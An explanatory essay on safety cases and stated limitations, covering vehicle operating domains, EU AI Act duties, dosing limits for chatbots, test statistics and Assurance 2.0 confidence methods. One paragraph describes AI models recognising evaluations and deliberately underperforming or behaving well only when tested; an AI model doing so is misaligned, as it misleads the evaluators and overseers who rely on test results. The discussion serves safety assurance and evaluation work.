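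Makers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speed, weather and time of day. Responsibility for keeping within the domain depends on the level of driving automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed but the driver supervises, the driver must judge whether conditions are suitable. At Level 3, the system must detect that it is about to leave its domain and prompt a person to take over. At Level 4, it must be able to reach a safe state, for example by stopping, even if nobody responds.

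A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 shows the weakness of relying on the driver to observe a declared limit. A Tesla with Autopilot switched on hit a lorry crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had allowed the driver to use it against the manufacturer's guidance and warnings. The board recommended that manufacturers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The car could have checked what kind of road it was on, so the manufacturer was better placed than the driver to enforce the limit.

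### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on "deployers", who use them in their work. Article 13 covers what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear. On limitations, they must cover at least:

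- the intended purpose, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs;
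- the measures for human oversight;
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

This is mainly a duty to inform. A provider could report that a diagnostic system is less accurate for children without saying what a hospital should do about it. A railway supplier would have to turn a comparable limitation into a condition, and state who must meet it and how that will be checked.

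The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk, they must stop using the system and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

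Together, the two articles partly meet the checks for a named party, enforcement and detection. How far they do so depends on how the limitation is worded. A hospital has to follow an instruction such as "Do not use for patients under 16", whereas "Accuracy is lower for patients under 16" is information it has to interpret. Providers who want a limit to be binding should write it as an instruction and make sure that the hospital's software has access to the patient's age.

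These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) gave the same dates and advised companies not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on when standards appear.

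If a high-risk system was put on the market before the relevant date, the Act's duties generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. In 2031, a private clinic could therefore still be using a system whose provider never had to supply the Article 13 information. Anyone reviewing that clinic's safety case would have to ask for the system's limitations directly.

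### General-purpose AI

These arrangements work best when a system has a definite use and a professional user, and a general-purpose AI assistant has neither. Its users decide what to do with it, and often don't think of themselves as operators. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), contrasts such systems with the aircraft and nuclear plants for which engineers developed safety cases. Those cases rely on well-specified boundaries and known ways of failing. A modern AI system behaves differently depending on the user's prompts, and its risks change when somebody trains it further, connects it to other software or uses it in a new setting. Developers discover some of its abilities only after training it.

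Suppose the terms of use for a general-purpose assistant exclude medical advice. A parent asks the assistant how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and it answers with a dose.

There is a reasonable argument for stating such limits anyway, because people can't allow for a weakness that nobody has told them about. *Recital 72*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that the rules on high-risk systems are meant to help deployers understand a system's strengths and limitations and meet their own duties. A hospital that learns that an assistant is unreliable on children's doses can block those questions, send them to a pharmacist or choose a different product.

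The objection is that a stated limit can move risk from the company that understands it to people who cannot manage it. The parent can't test the assistant and may never have read the terms. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that deployers' obligations do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the parent has no duty under the Act to keep to the limit. Meanwhile, the developer knows that parents ask about doses, and can see them doing so if it runs the service.

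Which argument is stronger depends on who can act on the information. The stated limit is useful to a hospital with pharmacists and its own software team, but for the parent it is mostly a way of assigning blame afterwards. Whether the developer can do better depends on how it releases the system, so the five checks give different results for an assistant on the developer's own website and for a model that anyone can download and run.

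| Check | Assistant on the developer's website | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Claim matches the limit | Yes, if the developer excludes dosing advice from the claim | Yes, but only on paper |
| Boundary can be observed | Partly: software can recognise a plain question about doses, but may miss one disguised as fiction or homework | Not by the developer, who never sees the questions |
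| Something enforces it | The assistant refuses or refers the user to a pharmacist | The developer can train the model to refuse, but users can train it not to |
| A party has accepted the duty | The developer | Nobody, unless a business takes it on for its own product |
| Breaches are detected and acted on | The developer can sample conversations and correct the assistant | The developer learns only of breaches that other people report |

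The developer has to do nearly all the work of enforcing "not for medical advice" on the website, but if it does, the statement can become a real limitation. It cannot rely on that limit for the downloadable model, because anyone who downloads the model is free to ignore it. The developer then has to argue that the model is acceptably safe even when people ask about doses, or accept that the safety case does not support a claim about open release.

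European lawmakers have already rejected reliance on a stated purpose in two narrow areas. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to an explanatory passage, the ban covers systems intended for this, as well as other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them, although the European Union allows for differences between systems, including open-source release. A provider who writes "not for creating intimate images" and adds no safeguards would not meet this standard. The rule applies only to these kinds of material, but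 the same test is sensible for any serious and foreseeable harm.

The railway practice of passing conditions along would be more promising when a business builds a specific product on a general-purpose model. The model's developer could state that the model is unreliable on children's doses. A company building a medicines chatbot could then either meet the condition, perhaps by taking every dose from a database that pharmacists maintain, or exclude children and enforce the exclusion. The company would have a much narrower use to defend and could know who its users are.

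However, the company may not control the model its application runs on. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers can update their models without notice, so the owner of an application can't assume that the version it assessed will stay in place. A condition the company met in March may therefore need checking again in April. If the supplier won't promise to announce updates or to keep the old version available, the company should treat that as a separate weakness in its safety case.

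### Gaps relabelled as limitations

Unacceptable limitations often appear late in a project. For example, a signal controller is due to the customer in January, but the climate chamber is booked until March, so someone suggests adding a low-temperature limitation to the manual. This need not be dishonest, since the engineers may believe that the controller works in the cold and see the missing tests as a formality and the limitation as ordinary caution.

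Limits can properly result from missing or disappointing tests, since most limits reasonably follow the extent of the evidence. NEN expects the safety validation report to record and justify departures from the validation plan and differences between expected and actual results, along with any application conditions that follow from them. If a condition resulted from a cancelled test, the report should record this so that reviewers can check what replaced the test.

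With or without such a trail, a few questions usually expose a relabelled gap.

- When did the limit first appear? Designers could work with a temperature limit in the original specification. They could not have done so with one that appeared the week after the cold tests were cancelled.
- Whose plans changed? If the supplier still expects to fit the same number of controllers on the same line, with no heaters, the limit has excluded nothing.
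- How often would ordinary use cross the boundary? Weather records might show 40 nights a year below −10 °C, and the timetable might have trains running on all of them.
- What would happen if somebody deleted the sentence? If no equipment, procedure, contract or training would change, the sentence is not doing any work.
- Could a modest design change make the limit unnecessary? If so, the supplier should explain why it prefers to leave the problem with its customer.

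Reviewers may still disagree about whether a limitation is acceptable. For example, a railway might agree to move trains to another line whenever the forecast is below −10 °C. This restricts operation, but forecasts can be wrong, and a manager under pressure to run trains may be tempted to trust an optimistic one. A reviewer could reasonably accept this plan for a lightly used freight line and refuse it for a busy passenger line.

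Descriptions of purpose need the same scrutiny as limits because they can also narrow a claim and, in the EU, reduce legal duties. The Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways an AI system becomes high-risk. An explanatory passage in the EU text ties the definition to the purpose the provider determines, and excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience. If a provider sells hospitals a prescription checker as a convenience feature, but knows that nurses have come to rely on it to catch overdoses, the description no longer matches the use. A reviewer should consider what nurses would do if the feature stopped working. If they would have to bring back a second manual check, they are relying on it for safety, and the safety case needs evidence that it catches overdoses.

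Reviewers who find a relabelled gap can let the project go ahead without accepting the label. The supplier could deliver the controllers in January in heated cabinets with working cut-outs, limit its claim to those conditions, and still run the cold tests in March. If the controllers pass at −25 °C with enough margin, the railway can apply to remove the heaters under a revised safety case. Until then, the maintenance department has to keep the heaters running, and the supplier should not sell the controller to anyone without heaters.

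## When supporting evidence is missing

The claim that the signal controller works at −25 °C has an evidence gap until the supplier runs its cold tests in March. Testing could still leave the claim without adequate evidence if the supplier runs too short a test, tests something other than the finished controller, or withholds the results from the reviewer. These gaps need different remedies.

### Four kinds of missing evidence

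If nobody has gathered the evidence, engineers have to plan and run the tests. They should first write down which results would support the claim and which would count against it, so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever results they get.

The supplier may instead have gathered the right kind of evidence but too little of it, for example by keeping one controller at −25 °C for a single night. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured a similar shortage in tests of AI models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. It compared the verdict on one answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, and using three answers instead of one raised agreement to 95%. A majority verdict can still be too lenient for a safety case, because a prompt that produced a harmful answer 9 times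 out of 20 would still be classed as safe.

Evidence can also be about something other than the finished controller, such as an older version or a bare circuit board. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a claim about what somebody measured from the useful claim drawn from it. For example, it may be true that the board worked at −25 °C, while the claim that the controller will work on this line has no support. More tests of the board would not help. The supplier has to test the finished controller or show that results for the board predict results for the controller.

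*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states that in medicine, too, a proxy supports a claim about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. In AI safety cases, a developer who hopes to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may choose a proxy task that is too hard. A model that fails it might still manage easier tasks that would help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a form of confirmation bias, and in their example the team switches to an easier task.

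Finally, the evidence may exist without the reviewer having seen it. For example, a component maker may have cold-test results but consider them confidential. The reviewer then needs access to the results rather than another test. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping detailed analyses outside the argument so that it stays short, but they expect reviewers to be able to make "deep dives" into them. An independent reviewer could read confidential results under an agreement and report whether they support the claim. Until that happens, the reviewer should treat the claim as having no evidence, because the unseen results may be old, partial or unfavourable.

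### "Unsupported" and "false"

Missing evidence affects more than the claim it would directly support. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, every claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the case gives no argument or evidence for it, or if there is an unresolved doubt about it. The doubt outweighs any favourable evidence until somebody investigates it.

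Most doubts are "exploratory" defeaters, which call a claim into question without contradicting it. If the investigation confirms one, the claim remains unsupported rather than false, because it could still be true for other reasons. An "exact" defeater states the opposite of the claim, so the claim is false if the defeater turns out to be true. A claim also counts as false if test results strongly contradict it. The table applies these rules to the claim "the controller works at −25 °C".

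| Finding | This claim | Claims above it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the controller in the cold | Unsupported | Unsupported | Run the tests |
| A reviewer suspects that the test chamber's thermometer was wrong | Unsupported | Unsupported | Check the thermometer |
| The check shows that the thermometer was wrong | Unsupported | Unsupported | Replace the evidence |
| The controller fails a sound test at −25 °C | False | Unsupported | Change the controller or the claim |

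When a lower claim is unsupported or false, every claim that rests on it, up to the top claim, becomes unsupported but not necessarily false. Suppose the claim "the line is safe in winter" rests on two lower claims: the controller works at −25 °C, and technicians can reach a faulty signal within an hour. If the controller fails in the cold, the line may still be safe, since a failed controller might turn every signal red. The safety case no longer justifies believing that the line is safe, but nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Concluding that the line is dangerous would be a logical error called denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception, when the lower claims together mean exactly the same as the claim above them.

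Neither status is good enough for approval. Bloomfield and Rushby accept missing parts while writers are still building a case, but call them "catastrophic" in a final evaluation. The distinction still matters because people respond to the two differently. If a reviewer reports an untested controller as a failed one, the supplier may redesign equipment that works. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A project team that files a failed test under "not yet demonstrated" can schedule more tests and carry on, although it already knows it has to change something.

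"Unsupported" also covers two situations, as the second and third rows show, so a reviewer has to look at the doubt itself to see whether it needs investigating or has already been confirmed. Goal Structuring Notation has no separate "unsupported" status, so projects that use it need to take extra care and could write the status next to the claim.

### How many clean tests are enough

For many claims, a short calculation shows whether there is too little evidence. Suppose the safety case for the medicines chatbot claims that the chatbot gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions about doses. The company has asked it 600 questions, and pharmacists found no dangerous answers.

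If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 trials this gives about 0.5%. If the chatbot failed more often than that, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no failures. The company has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails at most about 1 time in 200, which is five times the rate in its claim. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 dosing questions a year would give about 500 dangerous answers.

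Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound and is easy to do in a meeting. The exact formula gives the following sample sizes.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The company needs to ask another 2,395 questions and get a safe answer to each. A single dangerous answer would raise the total required to about 4,740. If the company corrects the chatbot after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the corrected chatbot is a new version.

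The company must also fix the number of trials in advance and report every series. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 600 questions without a failure. If the company makes ten trivial changes, runs 600 new questions after each and reports only a clean series, that chance rises to about 40%.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and come from real use. Trials are not independent if they share a cause of failure. For example, the 600 questions might be 60 sentences, each repeated with ten medicine names. If the chatbot handles all ten versions of a sentence in the same way, the company has in effect run only 60 trials, and the bound rises to 4.9%.

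*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI, shows how much the upper limit on an error rate can depend on the unit counted. Its evaluation produced no false admissions for 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. Counting components separately under each operating regime gives 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4%. This finer count includes components more than once, and the paper uses it only descriptively. The paper bases its formal verdict on the 20 components and a 20% tolerance that the researchers set beforehand. It also limits the result to the kinds of component and conditions sampled.

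An AI model can also undermine the independence of test results by recognising when it is being tested. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, thousands of clean results may all stem from that recognition and provide little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The questions also have to resemble the ones people will ask. Test writers tend to produce complete sentences with the patient's age and weight, while a worried parent may type half a sentence and leave out the weight. Kaur lists two conditions besides sample size: test inputs must represent those in deployment, and the model must also succeed on items outside the test, since it may only have learned to pass that test.

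Even a representative sample can contain too few of the riskiest cases. If 12 of the 600 questions are about infants, 12 clean answers give an upper bound of 22% for that group. To make a claim about infants, a company has to sample enough questions about them.

The pharmacists marking the answers can also miss failures. If they notice only half of the dangerous answers, the company's bound applies only to the rate of dangerous answers they notice. The bound on the rate of all dangerous answers is twice as high, at about 1%.

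### "No failures seen" and "shown safe"

People often treat a run without failures as proof of safety. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone judged safe because its last 100 flights had no issues. They class this as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. That seems a little harsh, because 100 representative flights are some evidence. They put an upper bound of 3% on the chance of failure per flight, so the drone could still fail once every 34 flights or so. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the drone flies over.

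A clean test result is weak evidence of safety when a dangerous system would probably have produced it too. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the worse model would give no harmful answers about 59% of the time, and the better one about 77% of the time. A developer who cites a clean result as proof of the improvement therefore has hardly any evidence for it, but the same benchmark is large enough to support a claimed rate of 1%.

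Testing alone cannot support a claim that failures are very rare. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) treats it as infeasible to show that software has an unsafe failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Showing this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

Kaur argues that for very rare harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones can help. In an invented example, a skilled team of attackers gets a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed attempt is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. The ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model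 has the lower of the two harm rates. However, if the team does equally well against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Anyone relying on such a team therefore needs to know how it performs against both kinds, and reported success rates seldom cover both.

### Expert opinion in place of tests

When tests are missing, writers sometimes use an expert's opinion to fill the gap. An electronics engineer with 20 years of experience might say that the signal controller will work in the cold. The reviewer should ask what the opinion is based on. If the engineer has seen tests of similar controllers, the writers can cite those tests, and the reviewer can judge how similar the controllers are. If there is nothing to cite, the opinion is an assumption and the cold tests are still missing.

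McDermid notes that human review depends on the reviewers' competence, which is uncertain. He argues that only testing validates people's understanding of the real world, including how operators behave. Experts are still needed to judge whether test questions resemble real ones, because no test can settle that completely. However, an expert's confidence that a test would succeed cannot substitute for running it.

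Safety case software can make it hard to see that an assumption has replaced missing evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as true if the writers designate and justify it as an assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest entering missing evidence as a temporary assumption to test whether the argument above it would work. This is useful while drafting, but if the assumption is still there at the final review, the diagram looks complete and no longer shows the gap. Reviewers should ask for a list of all assumptions and compare it with the original test plan.

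AI can also supply the opinions. Barrett and colleagues created a panel of 50 simulated experts by giving copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers regard this as preliminary support for the method. They then asked the panel about eight doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being confirmed, and the estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise.

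Such estimates could reasonably help a team decide which doubts to investigate first, as Barrett and colleagues propose. They also suggest using the panel to estimate how likely a claim is to be true given its evidence, which is riskier. Similar answers from copies of one model show that the method is consistent, but it could still be wrong about this system. Replacing a missing test with a figure of 90% would make the safety case look more precise without adding any observations.

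### Choosing what to do about a gap

The team can gather the evidence, weaken the claim, change the design so that it no longer needs the claim, or defer the work.

Gathering the evidence should be the default when the claim is important and the tests are feasible, because it is the only one of the four options that can reveal that the claim is false. When a team has many gaps, Barrett and colleagues would begin with doubts that challenge the reasoning, followed by those that could force the widest changes, so that the team doesn't waste work on parts it will have to redo. For the remaining doubts, they weigh the likely benefit of investigating against the effort. This only sets the order of work, and the team still has to resolve every doubt or explicitly accept it as residual.

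Weakening the claim is quick and honest if the weaker claim is still useful. The chatbot company could replace "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with "at most 1 in 200", which its 600 questions support if they meet the conditions above. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about cyber misuse, where a developer may be more confident in a limit on the probability of losses above a stated size than in a claim of no risk. But the higher-level claims must still follow from the weaker one. If the top claim depends on a rate of 0.1%, showing a rate of at most 0.5% doesn't close the gap. And if pharmacists consider one dangerous answer in 200 unacceptable, the company shouldn't release the chatbot, even though the evidence supports the weaker claim.

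A design change is most attractive when testing would take too long or the failure is too rare to measure. The chatbot could show doses only from a database that pharmacists maintain, instead of composing them itself. Instead of supporting a claim about composed doses, the company would then need to show that the database is correct and that the chatbot selects the right entry, both of which are easier to check. For a known flaw, Bloomfield and colleagues also mention adding a monitor that detects the hazardous condition during operation and masks it, though the monitor then needs its own evidence.

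Cost can properly influence both the choice between these options and how much evidence a claim needs. Standards for aircraft software and industrial control systems allow less rigour where a failure would do less harm, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as trading confidence for cost in lower-risk applications. For example, a chatbot that recommends films would need fewer than 2,995 clean answers.

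The cost of further testing does not change whether the existing evidence supports the claim. Suppose a pharmacist charges £20 to mark an answer, so the remaining 2,395 questions would cost £47,900. The company may decide that this is too much and take its doses from the database instead. It cannot keep the claim of 0.1% on the strength of 600 questions because the rest were too expensive to mark. The decision-maker should see both the price and the unsupported claim, and the statement "Further testing was not practicable" gives neither.

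### Deferring with an owner and a date

Deferral is easiest to defend when nothing depends on the claim yet. The signal supplier can postpone its cold tests because the railway is using heated cabinets for now. If the controllers were already running unheated, postponing the tests would mean running trains on an unsupported claim. Someone with authority would have to decide whether to allow that. Aviation and nuclear regulators have formal arrangements for such cases.

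A deferral without an owner or a date easily becomes permanent. The defeater card that Gohar and colleagues propose shows when somebody identified a problem, but not who must resolve it or by when, so projects should add fields for both. For the cold tests, the entry might read:

- Missing evidence: tests of three finished controllers at −25 °C, with the pass mark agreed in January.
- Owner: the supplier's head of testing, who controls the booking of the climate chamber.
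- Due date: 31 March.
- Protection until then: heated cabinets with working cut-outs.
- If the date passes: the heaters stay, and the supplier may not offer the controller for unheated use.

The owner should be one person in a named post, so that the duty passes to a successor if they leave. "The safety team" is too vague, and an engineer without control over the budget or the test equipment can't do much about a delay. Agreeing the pass mark early prevents an argument in March about whether two working controllers out of three are enough.

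The consequence of missing the date should take effect without a new decision. Here it does, because the heaters stay on. For a chatbot that is already answering questions, the company could program it to stop discussing doses if nobody has recorded the test results by the due date. Anyone who wants an extension should have to ask someone other than the owner and explain what has changed. After a second missed date, the decision-maker should assume that the evidence may never arrive and ask the team to weaken the claim or change the design.

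## When uncertainty remains after the evidence is in

Suppose the signal supplier runs its cold tests in March and all three controllers pass at −25 °C. That closes the evidence gap, but a reviewer may still wonder whether three controllers are typical of the thousands the factory will make, or whether two weeks in a climate chamber resembles twenty winters beside a railway line. This doubt is an unresolved uncertainty. Somebody may eventually accept it, but the team first needs to know how large it is and whether more testing would reduce it.

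### What more testing can reduce

Some uncertainty comes from chance. Components vary slightly, and occasionally a sound one fails. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this "aleatoric" uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and gives the example of how many sensors fail during a mission. Testing more controllers would improve the supplier's estimate of the failure rate but wouldn't lower the rate. To lower it, the supplier would have to change the design, perhaps by adding a second controller that takes over when the first fails.

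Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the world, such as doubt over whether the evidence is conclusive. More testing can reduce it if the tests address the question. If nobody knows how the controller performs over a whole winter, testing three controllers in the cold for four months is more useful than testing another hundred for two weeks.

Lack of knowledge can look like chance. If one controller in fifty fails in the cold, the failures may seem random until an engineer opens the failed units and finds they all contain solder from the same batch. The supplier can then reject the batch. Similarly, a chatbot's wording varies partly at random, but its developer could learn which questions lead to dangerous answers.

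Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors could include chance in the claim itself and treat lack of knowledge as a matter of confidence in the claim. For example, "The controller fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 winter nights" allows for chance, while "We are 95% confident of that" describes the team's knowledge. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster, who can be 95% confident in a forecast of sun if 19 out of 20 of their past forecasts of sun were right.

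The team may also not know which hazards exist. For example, engineers might find after the first winter that mice have nested in the heated cabinets and chewed the cables. Further cold tests in the climate chamber would not have revealed the problem, because the chamber had no mice, but a trial on a quiet line might have. Testing can find unlisted hazards only if it exposes the system to conditions the team did not plan, and even then it cannot show how many remain unlisted.

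Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why safety arguments for AI systems that act on their own in complicated settings leave more uncertainty than those for conventional systems. They expect some of it to remain whatever engineers do, because both the system and its environment are complex. To reduce the rest, they recommend causal models, which set out causes and effects in the environment and the system. For a self-driving car, a causal model might link low sun to glare, glare to a missed pedestrian, and a missed pedestrian to late braking. Engineers could then check whether their safety requirements cover each link, and choose tests for the links that look weak.

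A causal model can reveal combinations of causes that no one had considered, but only if someone has already thought of each cause. Burton and colleagues therefore also call for "reflective and iterative" assurance, in which engineers keep revisiting the argument and are open about how strong its claims are.

### Combining confidence in several claims

A decision-maker usually wants to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves. In Assurance 2.0, confidence in a claim is the assessors' estimate of the probability that it is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence. Assessors begin with the claims that rest directly on evidence and work upwards. They also estimate their confidence in each "side-claim", a condition that must hold for a step of reasoning to be sound. For example, a test of a computer program may count as evidence only if the testers ran the version that customers will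 use.

Let C be a claim that follows from the lower claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W. The product method multiplies the confidences:

conf(C) = conf(W) × conf(S₁) × … × conf(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

conf(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)]

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is 0.

The product gives the probability that W and all the lower claims are true if they are independent, meaning that learning that one is true does not change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on that probability whether or not they are independent. For example, if two lower claims each have a confidence of 0.9 and the side-claim is certain, the product is 0.81 and the sum of doubts gives at least 0.8. If the two claims can only fail together, for the same reason, the probability that both are true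 is 0.9.

### A worked example

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about the misuse of an advanced AI model for cyberattacks. The main claim in this part is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three lower-level claims support it. The researchers chose the confidence figures purely for illustration.

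| Lower claim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give the combined figures when they rework the example. Dividing these by the figures for the evidence gives the figures for the side-claims. Multiplying the combined figures gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 0.2. The doubts are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which add up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method gives 0.

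Without the side-claims, the product would be 0.43 and the sum of doubts would give 0.3. Writers who estimate only the quality of their evidence, and forget the conditions under which it counts, can easily double the apparent confidence.

The result measures how far this argument supports the claim. A result of 0 means that these figures guarantee no confidence in the claim, but the claim could still be true. Similarly, a result of 0.2 does not mean that the developer has an 80% chance of missing the seven-day limit. If detection took two days and the update took three, the first lower claim would be false, but the developer could still be on time.

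Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. The fragment has seven components: three items of evidence, their three side-claims, and a further side-claim that the three steps together are enough. Each component needs about 99.3% confidence, whichever method assessors use. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgements about future events, such as whether monitoring will catch an attack that nobody has invented yet. They add that the result applies to arguments in which every component must hold, and that several independent lines of support for one claim might give higher confidence.

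The probability that at least one doubt is correct equals the sum of the doubts when they are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can be correct together. In their derivation, the researchers mistakenly give the condition as independence. With two independent doubts of 0.1 each, the probability that at least one is correct is 0.19, because adding them to get 0.2 counts the cases where both are correct twice. The sum is an upper limit on the probability in every case, so their use of it as a limit is sound. But a reader who accepted the independence condition might reject the method for claims that share a cause of failure, where a limit that doesn't require independence is most useful.

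### The choice of formula

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. The calculated confidence falls with every level of the argument, so it is always very low for the top claim, and it depends little on how the argument works. They replace the two methods with a set of calculations, which assessors choose from according to how the lower claims are related. The table shows the results for three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

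| Relation between the lower claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using confidence in each step if the earlier ones succeed | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest of the three | 0.9 |
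| Independent support for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row because the developer can update the safety case only after detecting an attack. Its later steps are defined on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the figures was right in this case. The result stays at about 0.2.

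The remaining doubt in the table ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150, although the three starting figures barely change. A reviewer told that confidence is 0.997 should therefore first ask what relation the assessors assumed, and then ask about the evidence.

The new calculations can also give odd results. In one example, assessors are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from automated analysis of the code, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two are independent, combined confidence is 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two are diverse and independent enough, so they multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gave. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but a second favourable analysis should not reduce confidence. Even if the two overlap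 completely, the assessors still have the 95% from testing, whereas multiplying by 0.9 assigns zero confidence to that case.

### The dispute over numbers

The most thorough criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway of NASA (2016), which examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. The inventors had usually supported a method with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then changed them, keeping the inventors' weights and rules so that the results could not be blamed on misuse of the method. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Two of the other three had no example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit the test.

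With six methods, good evidence about some hazards could hide bad evidence about another. In a test of one of these methods, an argument covered 21 hazards, and the method scored the support for the top claim at 0.801. When the researchers made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable.

Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence had not changed. Engineers have some freedom in how finely they divide hazards, so a team could raise its score by splitting a few of them.

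In a third test, the researchers varied confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When this fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, the method's result for confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete is unlikely to be 86% confident that the system is safe.

In the research behind the twelve methods, only one experiment and one survey addressed accuracy. In the experiment, 31 master's students rated steps of arguments on a five-point scale. The method's ratings differed from theirs by roughly one point, about as much as the students' ratings differed from their own earlier ones. But the inventors had used the same students' answers to set up the method. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would make assessments more accurate. The other eight were neutral, and none of them had data on whether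 it did.

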